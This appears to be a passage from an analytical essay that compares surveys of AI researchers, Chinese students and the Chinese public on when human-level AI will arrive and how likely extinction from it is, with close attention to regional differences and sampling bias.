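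Each respondent also got one of three direct questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. On the general version, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. That share was 41% when the question set a limit of 100 years, and 51% when it named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The last result is slightly odd, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered this version and the general one, so the four-point difference could be chance. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

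The numbers were higher in 2022, when respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 14%, and 48% of respondents gave them at least 10%. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but 2% in 2019, according to Zhang and colleagues. The 2019 survey's definition of HLMI was easier to meet, which may partly explain the lower median.

### Asia compared with other regions

In an appendix on demographic groups, Grace and colleagues give the median answers by region of undergraduate study. The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.

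| Outcome | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment (direct questions) | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |

Asian-educated respondents look a little more hopeful than the rest in the first five rows, but twice as worried about extinction in the last row. Both impressions are probably exaggerated, because people asked for a probability tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%. The median then stays at 5% until half the group answers 10% or more, when it jumps to 10%. In the overall results, for example, the median was 5% for the general extinction question and 10% for the question about losing control, although the shares answering 10% or more were only four percentage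 points apart.

The printed figures show how small the regional difference on extinction could be. Across the three direct questions together, about 46.5% of respondents gave at least 10%. Suppose that 39% of them had studied in Asia, as among the people who gave HLMI forecasts and whose region the team knew. For the Asian median to be 10%, at least half of that group must have answered 10% or more. The share among everyone else was then at most

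(46.5% − 0.39 × 50%) / 0.61 ≈ 44%

The two groups differed by at least six points. With groups of roughly 1,000 and 1,600 people, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so I expect the difference is real.

It could still be far smaller than a doubling. Grace and colleagues write only that region affected the answers "somewhat", and they report no statistical test.

The two groups could have the same median for extremely bad outcomes and still differ in the same way. If 48% of the Asian-educated group and 32% of everyone else had given at least 10%, the overall share would be the 38% that the survey found, and both medians could still be 5%. The two results are therefore compatible. Asian-educated respondents may have been somewhat more likely than others to give extinction a substantial probability on both questions, but this would raise their median only if at least half of them gave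 higher answers.

The appendix should be read with some caution because two of its tables may conflict. In one, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In the next, the median for people who had thought more is 5%. If the tables define the group in the same way, they can't both be right, because the first implies a median above 10%. The regional medians may be fine, but someone should recompute them from the posted data before relying heavily on them.

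The appendix has no regional figures, including for Asia, on some questions where a comparison would be especially interesting. For example, 73% of all respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

### Safety, trust and military work in the 2019 survey

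The 2019 survey has no such gap for safety research. For several other questions, it reports results for graduates of Chinese universities separately from those for other Asian-educated respondents. Only 9 to 43 China-educated people answered each question, so most differences of less than about 0.4 points on the scales below could be due to chance.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Zhang and colleagues defined this research broadly, as work on making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends, so someone could support it without worrying about extinction. Support did not differ significantly by region. On a five-point scale, with other characteristics held constant, US-educated respondents scored 0.09 points higher than Asian-educated ones and Europe-educated respondents 0.13 points higher, with standard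 errors of about 0.2. A gap much larger than half a point is therefore unlikely, but a small one in either direction is possible. China-educated respondents reported knowing less about AI safety research than US-educated ones (an average of 1.98 against 2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4).

The survey also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years, how much respondents trusted various organizations to develop AI in the public interest, and whether they supported research for military and intelligence purposes. The table's column for the rest of Asia was calculated by removing the China-educated respondents from the published Asian averages.

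| Question and scale | China | Rest of Asia | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safe AI aligned with human values (0 to 3) | 2.53 | 2.50 | 2.19 | 2.23 |
| Importance of preventing abusive AI surveillance (0 to 3) | 2.10 | 2.61 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| Importance of reducing risks from US–China competition (0 to 3) | 2.26 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.59 |
| Trust in the Chinese government (0 to 3) | 1.30 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
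| Trust in the US government (0 to 3) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Support for work on lethal autonomous weapons (−2 to 2) | −0.89 | −1.29 | −1.24 | −1.46 |
| Support for work on surveillance for intelligence agencies (−2 to 2) | 0.21 | −0.21 | −0.34 | −0.52 |

The first row is the closest to a question about catastrophic risk. Respondents from China and the rest of Asia gave almost the same answer, and both groups rated the problem more important than Americans and Europeans did. The difference between Asia as a whole and North America is 0.33 points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.05 to 0.6. But the survey covered 13 problems, so there is about an even chance that at least one comparison would look significant by luck. China-educated and US-educated respondents gave nearly identical answers (2.58 and 2.57) on preventing critical failures of AI systems, such as a power outage lasting several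 days.

On other questions, an Asian average would misrepresent people from China. China-educated respondents gave the Chinese government a trust score of 1.30, slightly better than "not too much trust". Other Asian-educated respondents gave it 0.19, about the same as Americans did, so the published Asian average of 0.61 describes neither group. China-educated respondents also saw surveillance as a less important problem than other Asians did. The 2023 figures may hide similar differences, because the median of 10% for extinction could come mostly from Chinese graduates, mostly from Indian ones, or equally from both.

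China-educated respondents trusted both Chinese and Western companies more than US-educated respondents did. Averaged across the companies in the survey, their scores were 1.29 for Chinese companies and 1.56 for Western ones, compared with 0.46 and 1.16 among US-educated respondents. Both groups trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones, but the gap was much smaller among China-educated respondents. Each group trusted the military of the country where it was educated more than the other country's. China-educated respondents scored the Chinese military at 1.01 and the American one at 0.56, while US-educated respondents scored them at 0.27 and 0.92. China-educated respondents trusted the European Union (2.06) and the United Nations (1.85) more than any government or military.

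The questions about military work named the country where each respondent did research, so a graduate of a Beijing university who worked in California gave an opinion on whether researchers in the United States should build weapons for the American military. Only 12% of all respondents worked in Asia, while 39% had studied there, so most Asian-educated respondents were judging work for the armed forces of a country outside Asia. China-educated respondents opposed autonomous weapons less strongly than the other groups did, though the difference from US-educated respondents could be chance. They were also the only group to lean slightly in favor of surveillance work, but neither result shows what they thought of Chinese military AI.

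### Surveys since 2023

A survey from University College London reached many more people who work in China. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,765 people who named the country where they worked, about 300 (8%) named China. The questionnaire was in English only.

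According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% of respondents thought that AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. The most common answer to an open question about their biggest worry about AI was malicious use, with 11% of answers, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control.

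O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a sign that existential risk gets too much attention. The figure is good evidence that few researchers consider extinction their top concern, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, so the result is compatible with the medians of 5% and 10% from the year before.

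The paper does not break these answers down by country. O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, type of employer, optimism, views of the public and belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. They also compared researchers in the United Kingdom with the rest and found no substantial differences on major issues. A similar check for China would be possible with 300 people, at least for the common worries. It would be hard for existential risk, because only about ten respondents in China would have named it if they answered like everyone else.

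O'Donovan and colleagues also summarize a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The summary has no regional figures. The first result doesn't necessarily imply a long timeline, since someone could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect a new method to arrive soon.

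More recent news suggests that researchers have become more cautious, though the surveys' questions are too different to measure a trend. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI systems. In the 2023 conference survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. In the London survey, about 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed. The majority in the new survey could exist with or without the support of researchers in China.

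### Whether people who expect AI sooner fear it more

Expecting HLMI early could raise someone's estimate of the risk in two ways. Early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe beforehand, which could make HLMI more dangerous once it exists. Early arrival also leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen within a fixed period, which matters only for the question about the next 100 years.

The second effect is too small to explain the regional difference. Take the rough estimates from the 2023 survey, in which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 18 years for Asian-educated respondents and within 29 years for everyone else. On exponential curves, the probability that it arrives within a century is

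1 − 2^(−100/18) ≈ 98% for the Asian-educated group

1 − 2^(−100/29) ≈ 91% for everyone else

If both groups thought that HLMI, once built, had a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similar, their estimates for the century would be about 4.9% and 4.5%. An 11-year difference in timelines could not turn 5% into 10% just by making HLMI more likely to arrive this century. Most respondents also got a version of the question without a time limit, where the effect would be even smaller. If timelines explain the higher Asian median, people who expect HLMI sooner must also think it would be more dangerous.

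The regional data can't settle whether researchers with earlier timelines are more worried about catastrophic risk. Asian-educated respondents had earlier dates and a higher median probability for extinction, which is consistent with such a link, but they also had a higher median for extremely good outcomes. There are also only a few regions to compare, and they differ in many ways besides their timelines. The regional pattern could even be the opposite of the individual one. If people with early dates were less worried than their colleagues within every region, but Asian-educated respondents generally gave higher probabilities of extinction, they would still have both the earliest dates and the highest level of worry as a group.

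Changes over time, however, make it hard to believe that timelines are the main influence on researchers' views of the risk. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast moved by only one year, yet the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved from 20% to 10%. Each survey had different respondents, so these shifts don't show how any individual's views changed.

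The London survey has the most direct evidence about individuals, although its question was whether AGI was inevitable, not when it would come. Among respondents who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. But they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and, according to Tech Brew, to see more benefits than risks. Believing AGI is inevitable seems to go with greater hopes and, for a small minority, greater fears, which resembles the pattern among Asian-educated respondents in 2023. A proper test would compare each person's HLMI date with their estimate of extinction risk, separately for each region, and the answers that Grace and colleagues have posted may be enough to do it.

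## Surveys carried out inside China

Very few surveys run in China have asked AI researchers about human-level AI. The most useful is Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, in which 68% of participants thought Strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans and 77% favored developing it. Fewer than a third of them worked in AI. Later surveys in China have asked about narrower topics, such as a pause in training large models, or have polled students and the general public instead of researchers.

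### Who answered in 2021

Yi Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the founding director of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, where Kang Sun is a research fellow. Their 13-question survey was online from May 18 to July 14, 2021, and they published the results in March 2023. They received 1,049 responses and threw out 17 as invalid. Answers were anonymous, and participants could skip questions, as nearly a quarter did with the one about the benefits of Strong AI.

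Zeng and Sun describe the participants as mainly young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields, along with people from other fields. This is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which 29% worked in AI and 38% had "other professions", unless many of those with "other professions" were students.

The participants also included 63 senior scientists invited by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and three Chinese professional societies for computing, AI and automation. All held honors such as a society fellowship. The group is small, and some may work more on automation or computing than on AI, but no other survey seems to report separately on leading scientists in China.

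### When participants expected Strong AI

More than 76% of participants in AI research and development thought Strong AI was achievable, and those in other fields gave similar answers. Participants most often chose 2050 as the date, followed by "after 2120".

Zeng and Sun added up everyone who chose any date for Strong AI, from the earliest option through "after 2120", and got 89.08% of participants. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, misread this as around 90% believing Strong AI would only appear after 2120, though the wording of Zeng and Sun's summary makes the mistake easy. The 89.08% includes anyone who expected Strong AI within ten years, so it doesn't show how soon participants expected it. The other 11% presumably thought it would never come.

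Among AI scholars and developers the corresponding figure was 87.88%, which is consistent with 261 of 297 people choosing a date and 36 choosing none. According to Zeng and Sun, people in AI and the natural sciences were more likely than humanities scholars and people in other professions to say that Strong AI would never exist.

Zeng and Sun suggest that Chinese scholars may expect Strong AI somewhat later than experts elsewhere. They base this on comparing their 89% figure with the date 2109 from Toby Walsh's 2017 survey, which was the median date by which AI experts thought human-level AI would be 90% likely. The two results can't be compared, because the 89% is a share of people and Walsh's 90% is a degree of confidence.

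The most popular answer, 2050, was 29 years away in 2021, and the 2016 pooled forecast of the 36 China-educated conference authors reached 50% after a similar 28 years. I wouldn't make much of this match, because the most popular answer to a multiple-choice question is not necessarily near the median and depends on how far apart the choices are. If the list had jumped from 2030 to 2050, for example, everyone who expected Strong AI in the 2040s would have had to pick one of those two dates.

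The answers about dates are also inconsistent with the answers about whether Strong AI is possible. Among people in AI, about 76% said it was achievable, yet 88% chose a date, so at least one in ten gave a date for something they had not said was achievable. Some of them may have used "after 2120" as a softer way to say "never", which would help explain why that option came second.

The senior scientists answered a more specific question. Zeng and Sun asked what level of "autonomous AI", meaning AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment, would exist by 2030 at most, using animals as the scale. The percentages fit 62 people:

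| Highest level by 2030 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous AI before 2030 | 27.42% | 17 |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 8.06% | 5 |
| Fruit fly | 20.97% | 13 |
| Zebrafish | 8.06% | 5 |
| Rat | 16.13% | 10 |
| Marmoset | 8.06% | 5 |
| Human | 4.84% | 3 |
| Impossible to achieve | 6.45% | 4 |

Only three of these scientists thought AI could reach the human level by 2030, and more than half chose the fruit fly, something lower or nothing at all. They gave these answers more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The scale is also harder to apply now, because current AI systems write software and prove theorems, and it is unclear which animal those abilities correspond to. Someone who thinks that reaching the rat level requires coping with the physical world as well as a rat does could still say that AI has not reached it.

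Most respondents who doubted that human-level AI would arrive by 2030 still thought it was possible in the long run. About 81% of the senior scientists thought Strong AI could eventually be achieved. Those who disagreed argued, for example, that current scientific methods can't reproduce the way human intelligence forms, or that computers still rest on mathematical logic.

### Dangerous, but worth building

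The 68% who saw an existential risk were answering a question about Strong AI in general, with no date or probability. Zeng and Sun report that people outside AI were more likely to believe in the risk than people in the field, so the share among AI scholars and developers must have been somewhat below 68%. Among the senior scientists it was 72%, or 44 of the 61 who seem to have answered. With so few people, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the senior scientists may have been either more worried than the others or less worried.

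In the whole sample, 77% supported developing Strong AI, as did 79% of the senior scientists. Support was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%, but there were only about 55 of them.

Many participants must have held both views. If everyone answered both questions, the share who thought Strong AI posed an existential risk and still wanted to develop it was at least

68.4% + 77.1% − 100% = 45.5%

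and among the senior scientists it was at least 51%. These views are compatible. A person might put the risk at 2% and the benefits very high, or expect researchers to make Strong AI safe before anyone builds it. About 69% of participants also thought that Strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans.

In the open answers about risk, participants most often mentioned losing control of Strong AI. Many also worried about unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor, while some mentioned machines ruling or replacing humans. The senior scientists' reasons included competition for resources, machines' unlimited lifespan and the lack of any trustworthy guarantee of safety. Researchers in other countries make much the same arguments, so at least some Chinese scientists had thought about catastrophic risk well before it became a common topic in 2023.

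The 68% does not show that Chinese participants were more worried than the authors in the international surveys. At least half of the authors surveyed in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more, and many of them might also have answered yes if asked a yes-or-no question.

### What people who build large models thought of a pause

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zeng's group soon surveyed people in China about the proposal. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the answers of 566 people from most of China's provinces, who had completed an anonymous online questionnaire by April 4.

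About a third of respondents wanted a pause, with about 27% supporting the pause as proposed and another 6% wanting to pause all research on large models. Another 31% were opposed, and 30% thought a pause would not work. Supporters cited opaque models, misuse, loss of control and threats to human existence. Opponents argued that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, that development and governance can proceed together, or that nobody would actually stop. A few thought large models were too weak to warrant the concern.

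This survey has separate results for people who work on large models, who are probably the best placed to carry out a pause. The published percentages are consistent with a group of about 70 people. Of these, 46% opposed a pause, compared with about 28% of everyone else, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. But 27% of the large-model group supported some kind of pause, not much below the 33% in the whole sample. The group was also less likely than other respondents to think a pause pointless.

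The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence asked whether every large model used in services to society should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Of the people working on large models, 81% said yes, as did 93% of other AI researchers and 91% of all participants. Among those who opposed the pause, 83% agreed. The question did not say what the framework would require, and few people oppose safety in general, so these high percentages are limited evidence of support for any particular rule.

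These results do not measure how likely participants thought a catastrophe was. A researcher might oppose a pause because the risk seems small, or because rivals abroad would continue. About 86% of all participants expected continued work on large models to have a positive effect on society, but some of them may also see a small chance of disaster.

### The gap since 2023

There seem to be no published results from any later survey run in China on when AI researchers expect human-level AI or how likely they think a catastrophe is. The two surveys by Zeng's group predate DeepSeek's rise, and the forecast dates for Strong AI also predate ChatGPT.

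Some newer surveys are partly relevant. The 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues included researchers in China, but there are no published results for them as a group. Yicai's *China Is Making Most Effective Use of AI in Research* describes a survey of more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries by the publisher Elsevier and a Chinese association for science policy research. Among Chinese respondents, 68% said that AI tools gave them more choices, compared with 29% of Americans. These respondents were scientists describing their use of AI at work, and those who like the tools may have no opinion about superintelligence.

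Visitors' reports give some idea of what researchers in Chinese companies think, but not how common those views are. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, about the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese labs define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work". This definition is vaguer than that of HLMI and may be easier to meet, so a survey that asked these labs' staff about "AGI" without defining it would probably get earlier dates than one that asked about HLMI.

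*Mandate of AI*, an essay by a writer who grew up in China, describes a nine-day trip in 2026 to nearly every major Chinese lab. Many of the researchers there concentrated intensely on the technology and, unlike many of their counterparts in Silicon Valley, did not seem to see the fate of humanity as their responsibility. This observation is about what the researchers consider their job, and they may still think humanity is in danger.

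### What students at two elite universities think

In the best-known recent survey from China, Corvino and Li polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, both in Beijing, on April 18–20, 2024. Their summary lists 510 students from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking University, but the methods note reverses the two figures.

Corvino and Li recruited participants through each university's "Treehole" (树洞), an online platform that only current students can use. Participants stated their university and gave their WeChat IDs to receive a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). Collecting the IDs stopped people from answering twice on one account, and checking IP addresses helped screen out outsiders. About 60% of participants were men, which Corvino and Li think is close to the proportion at the two universities.

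The paper does not report what the participants studied, but it describes Tsinghua as more scientifically oriented and notes that students there reported knowing more about AI.

Many of the questions were Chinese versions of questions from American polls, so that the answers would be comparable. Some terms had no natural Chinese equivalent. Corvino and Li replaced "transformative AI", for example, with the Chinese for "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能). The table gives seven of the nine questions, with rounded answers.

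| Question or statement | Agree or worried | Neutral or unsure | Disagree or not worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| Worried about AI's effects on own daily life | 31% | 20% | 49% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 26% | 14% | 61% |
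| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% |

The body of the report is a more reliable source for these results than its summary. The summary gives 31% for government regulation and 7% for cooperation, evidently because 85.31% and 60.7% lost the digits before the decimal point.

Of the students surveyed, 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation. Corvino and Li take this to mean that students think AI needs cooperation to be safe. That is the most natural reading, but a pessimist who thought AI would be unsafe either way should also have disagreed.

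American polls have also found majority support for regulating AI. In one that Corvino and Li cite, 82% of adults favored it, although other polls with different wording found 70% and 55%. The combination of such strong support with so much optimism is more unusual. Some respondents may also have agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI because that was the safe answer, a possibility Corvino and Li acknowledge.

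The students' views on a pause differed clearly from those of American adults, 51% of whom supported one and 25% opposed it in a poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organization. The students also seem more opposed than participants in the 2023 Chinese survey (43% compared with 31%), but that survey let people say that a pause would not work. The student survey did not offer that option, so students who thought this had to disagree or stay neutral. The difference therefore does not show that opposition had grown.

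Only 17% of the students thought AI could threaten the human race, or 21% if the undecided are left out. In Zeng and Sun's earlier survey, 68% of participants saw an existential risk. This gap of about 50 points between two Chinese samples is far larger than any regional difference on extinction in the international surveys.

Much of the difference may come from the questions. Zeng and Sun asked about Strong AI, which by definition at least matches humans in every respect. Their participants could say that it would be dangerous even if they thought it would never exist. Corvino and Li asked students about "machines with AI", and only half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans. Their question also asked about worry, and people can accept that a risk exists without worrying about it. The two samples also differ in age and occupation, so there is no way to tell how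 much each factor contributed.

### Third among AI worries, last among causes of extinction

The two remaining questions asked students to rank risks, and the results seem to conflict. Among the risks posed by AI, students ranked existential risk third overall, behind surveillance and misinformation and ahead of political tension, inequality, bias and the welfare of AI systems. But when they ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) came last, after nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

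The two lists compare extinction from AI with different items, and its rank shows only which of those items were rated higher or lower. A hypothetical student might put the chance of extinction at 2% from nuclear war, 1.5% from climate change, 1% from a pandemic, 0.8% from a natural disaster and 0.5% from AI, and would therefore rank AI last.

For the other question, suppose the student weighs each harm by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Extensive surveillance is 80% likely and counts as 1 unit of harm, misinformation is 90% likely and counts as 0.7, growing inequality is 70% likely and counts as 0.6, and extinction counts as 100. The scores are then

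surveillance: 0.80 × 1 = 0.80

misinformation: 0.90 × 0.7 = 0.63

extinction: 0.005 × 100 = 0.50

inequality: 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42

Extinction is now third, though its probability is still 0.5%. The student's answers are consistent, because one question was about which cause is most likely and the other was about which risk is most concerning, which also depends on severity.

Disagreement among students probably contributed as well. Existential risk was the second most common first choice, behind surveillance, which 26.6% of students put first. If there were seven options, the other six shared the remaining 73.4%, so existential risk, as the largest of the six, must have had between 12.2% and 26.6%. The 17% of students who thought AI could threaten the human race would have been enough to put it second, even if most other students ranked it low. A risk that a minority puts first and many others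 put near the bottom will do better on first choices than on the overall ranking, as existential risk did here.

American adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them an almost identical question, so the ranking doesn't support the idea that Chinese students are unusually unconcerned about extinction. The students' answers to the question about a threat to the human race support it more, since 44% of American adults in a YouGov poll with similar wording thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction. But the YouGov poll used a different answer scale, and its respondents were adults of all ages and backgrounds, while the students came from two elite universities.

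### How hopeful the Chinese public is

Several recent polls have found the Chinese public very positive about AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites the 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) gives a Chinese figure of 69% without naming the survey. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports the same figure for China, and 35% for the United States, from a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG.

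A larger poll that offered a middle option had more mixed results. *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of Chinese citizens' understanding of AI and attitudes towards it, used the 2024 round of China's national survey of scientific literacy. Interviewers visited some people at home, and others answered online after receiving a text message. The AI questions went to 15,149 people aged 18 to 69 from every province of mainland China, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population by sex, age and region.

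When asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 48.4% of respondents were equally hopeful and worried, and only 31.6% were clearly more hopeful. Of the same respondents, 83.2% were confident about the development of AI in China. People who are equally hopeful and worried may well choose the benefits when they have to say whether benefits outweigh risks. This could explain part of the gap between 31.6% and figures like 69% or 85%.

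More than 40% of the public also expected AI to replace the job they had or wanted. The share was 47% among people with at most primary education and 34% among university graduates. Asterisk suggests that for people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, enthusiasm for AI can be hard to distinguish from fear of being left behind. The poll can't test that idea, but it shows that people can support AI and still expect to lose their jobs to it.

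### Why students and the public can't stand in for researchers

None of the public poll's ten questions about AI was about human-level AI or extinction. Wanting a robot to do the housework does not show whether someone thinks superintelligence would be safe. Only 12.5% of respondents said they understood AI very or fairly well.

Attitudes also varied with education and occupation. Tang and colleagues found that 28% of university graduates and 37% of students said they understood AI well, compared with 7% of people with at most primary education. Graduates were also more willing to make AI part of their work and lives. AI researchers, who know the most about AI, may be the most enthusiastic, but the poll had no separate category for them. Greater enthusiasm for using AI also does not necessarily mean a lower estimate of catastrophic risk.

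Students at Tsinghua and Peking University are closer to researchers in age and education than the public is, but without data on their fields of study, nobody can identify those who know the subject well. About 178 students, or 17% of the sample, thought AI could threaten the human race. If a tenth of the sample, about 103 students, studied AI, those 178 could have included all of the AI students or none of them.

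Tsinghua students said they knew more about AI than Peking University students did, and they were less likely to expect it to become more intelligent than humans. If knowing more about AI makes people more skeptical of this, AI researchers might be more skeptical than either group. But the two student bodies differ in other ways, and the views of both could be far from those of people who train models for a living.

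Zeng's surveys are better evidence on this point because people inside and outside AI answered the same questions. Their answers hardly differed on whether Strong AI is possible, but people in AI were less convinced of existential risk than others, and those who worked on large models were considerably more opposed to a pause. A poll of students or the public might therefore come close to researchers' views on one question and miss them by nearly 20 points on another, and there would be no way to know in advance which questions it would get wrong.

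## Who gets into the samples and who does not

Unlike polls of students and the public, surveys of conference authors question AI researchers, but most researchers in China never answer one. Some don't publish at the conferences surveyed, some never get the invitation, and most of those who get it ignore it. People in Asia answered the 2023 survey somewhat less often than others, though this alone hardly changes the results. It would matter much more if people who expect human-level AI soon were more likely to answer in one region than in another, and no published analysis tests for that.

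### From a published paper to a completed survey

The 2023 survey has the most detailed record of where it lost people.

| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Published at one of six venues in 2022 | about 21,800 |
| The team found an email address | 20,066 |
| The email did not bounce | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |

Grace and colleagues give only totals for these stages, so the losses in China are a matter of inference.

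Many researchers are left out before sampling begins. *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (凤凰网, 2026) cites a count by the data company Digital Science of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. NeurIPS accepted papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and 41% of those sampled worked in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. Applied to all the authors, that share gives about 10,500 people, or a fifth of the 51,000. The rest include people who publish elsewhere, and the survey's list of conferences had none specializing in computer vision or language processing.

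One venue on the list, IJCAI, is very popular in China. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that Chinese authors submitted the most papers in 2026, even though the China Computer Federation had lowered the conference's ranking. Visa problems kept many of them from attending, but they could still be included in a survey because the team works from lists of authors.

Missing and dead email addresses removed about 15% of the names. These losses were probably heavier among Chinese authors. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. University addresses often stop working after graduation. Many Chinese names also become identical when written in the Latin alphabet, which makes it harder to find the right address.

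About 82% of the people whose email did not bounce never opened the survey, by far the largest loss at any stage. The invitation was in English, and most recipients had ten days to respond. Some emails presumably went to spam folders, and a request in a second language is easier to put off.

The reward may also have encouraged fewer people to respond in China. In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, and the group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate. The team then offered the money to everyone, but the payment service could not send rewards to some participants. The invitation warned that people in some countries could only choose a charitable donation. Grace and colleagues don't name the countries. If China was one of them, researchers there had less reason to take part.

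About 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The team discarded some answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later years, since a milestone can't be less likely to happen by 2043 than by 2033. People reading in a second language might make this mistake more often.

### What the responder checks found

To see who had answered the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders. People in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate, or about 12.6% instead of 15%. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate, or about 10%.

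Industry researchers' share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents. This figure compares shares, not response rates, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. It implies that about 10% of industry researchers responded, which is 65% of the overall response rate. If the effects of region and employer were independent, the response rate for company researchers in Asia would be about 8%. People who build large models at Chinese companies were therefore probably among the least likely to respond.

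The lower response from Asia has little effect on the overall forecast. Asian-educated respondents were 39% of those whose region the team knew, and dividing by 0.84 to correct for the lower response raises this to 46%. If their forecast is roughly 18 years and everyone else's is roughly 29, as estimated earlier, the correction brings the overall date forward by less than a year. It doesn't change the gap between the regions, because each region's forecast is an average of only its own respondents.

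The check and the forecast comparison may define region differently. The forecast comparison groups people by where they took their undergraduate degree, while the check refers to "people in Asia", which could mean people who studied there or people who worked there. A Tsinghua graduate at a company in California might therefore be counted under Asia in the forecast comparison but not in the check. The check also covered only 369 responders, whereas the forecast comparison has a region for 1,609, so at least some of the regional data must come from another source.

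In 2019, Zhang and colleagues looked up where respondents and 446 non-respondents worked and had studied. The same share of each group, 12%, worked in Asia, but 39% of respondents had studied there, compared with 43% of non-respondents. For 2016, Grace and colleagues reported that 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents had done their undergraduate study in Asia. Either difference could be due to chance, though both point in the same direction as the 2023 check.

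A comparison with NeurIPS also suggests that the survey underrepresented researchers educated in Asia. The Carnegie Endowment figures imply that graduates of Chinese universities alone were 46% of NeurIPS authors in 2022, yet only 39% of the 2023 respondents with a known region had studied anywhere in Asia. The underrepresentation was at least as large as the 84% suggests, unless the other five venues had far fewer Asian-educated authors.

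Researchers educated in Asia were also roughly half as likely as the others to answer a second time. They made up 14% of the 2016 respondents who answered again in 2019, but 29% of those who did not. The link was no longer significant when the team considered several characteristics together.

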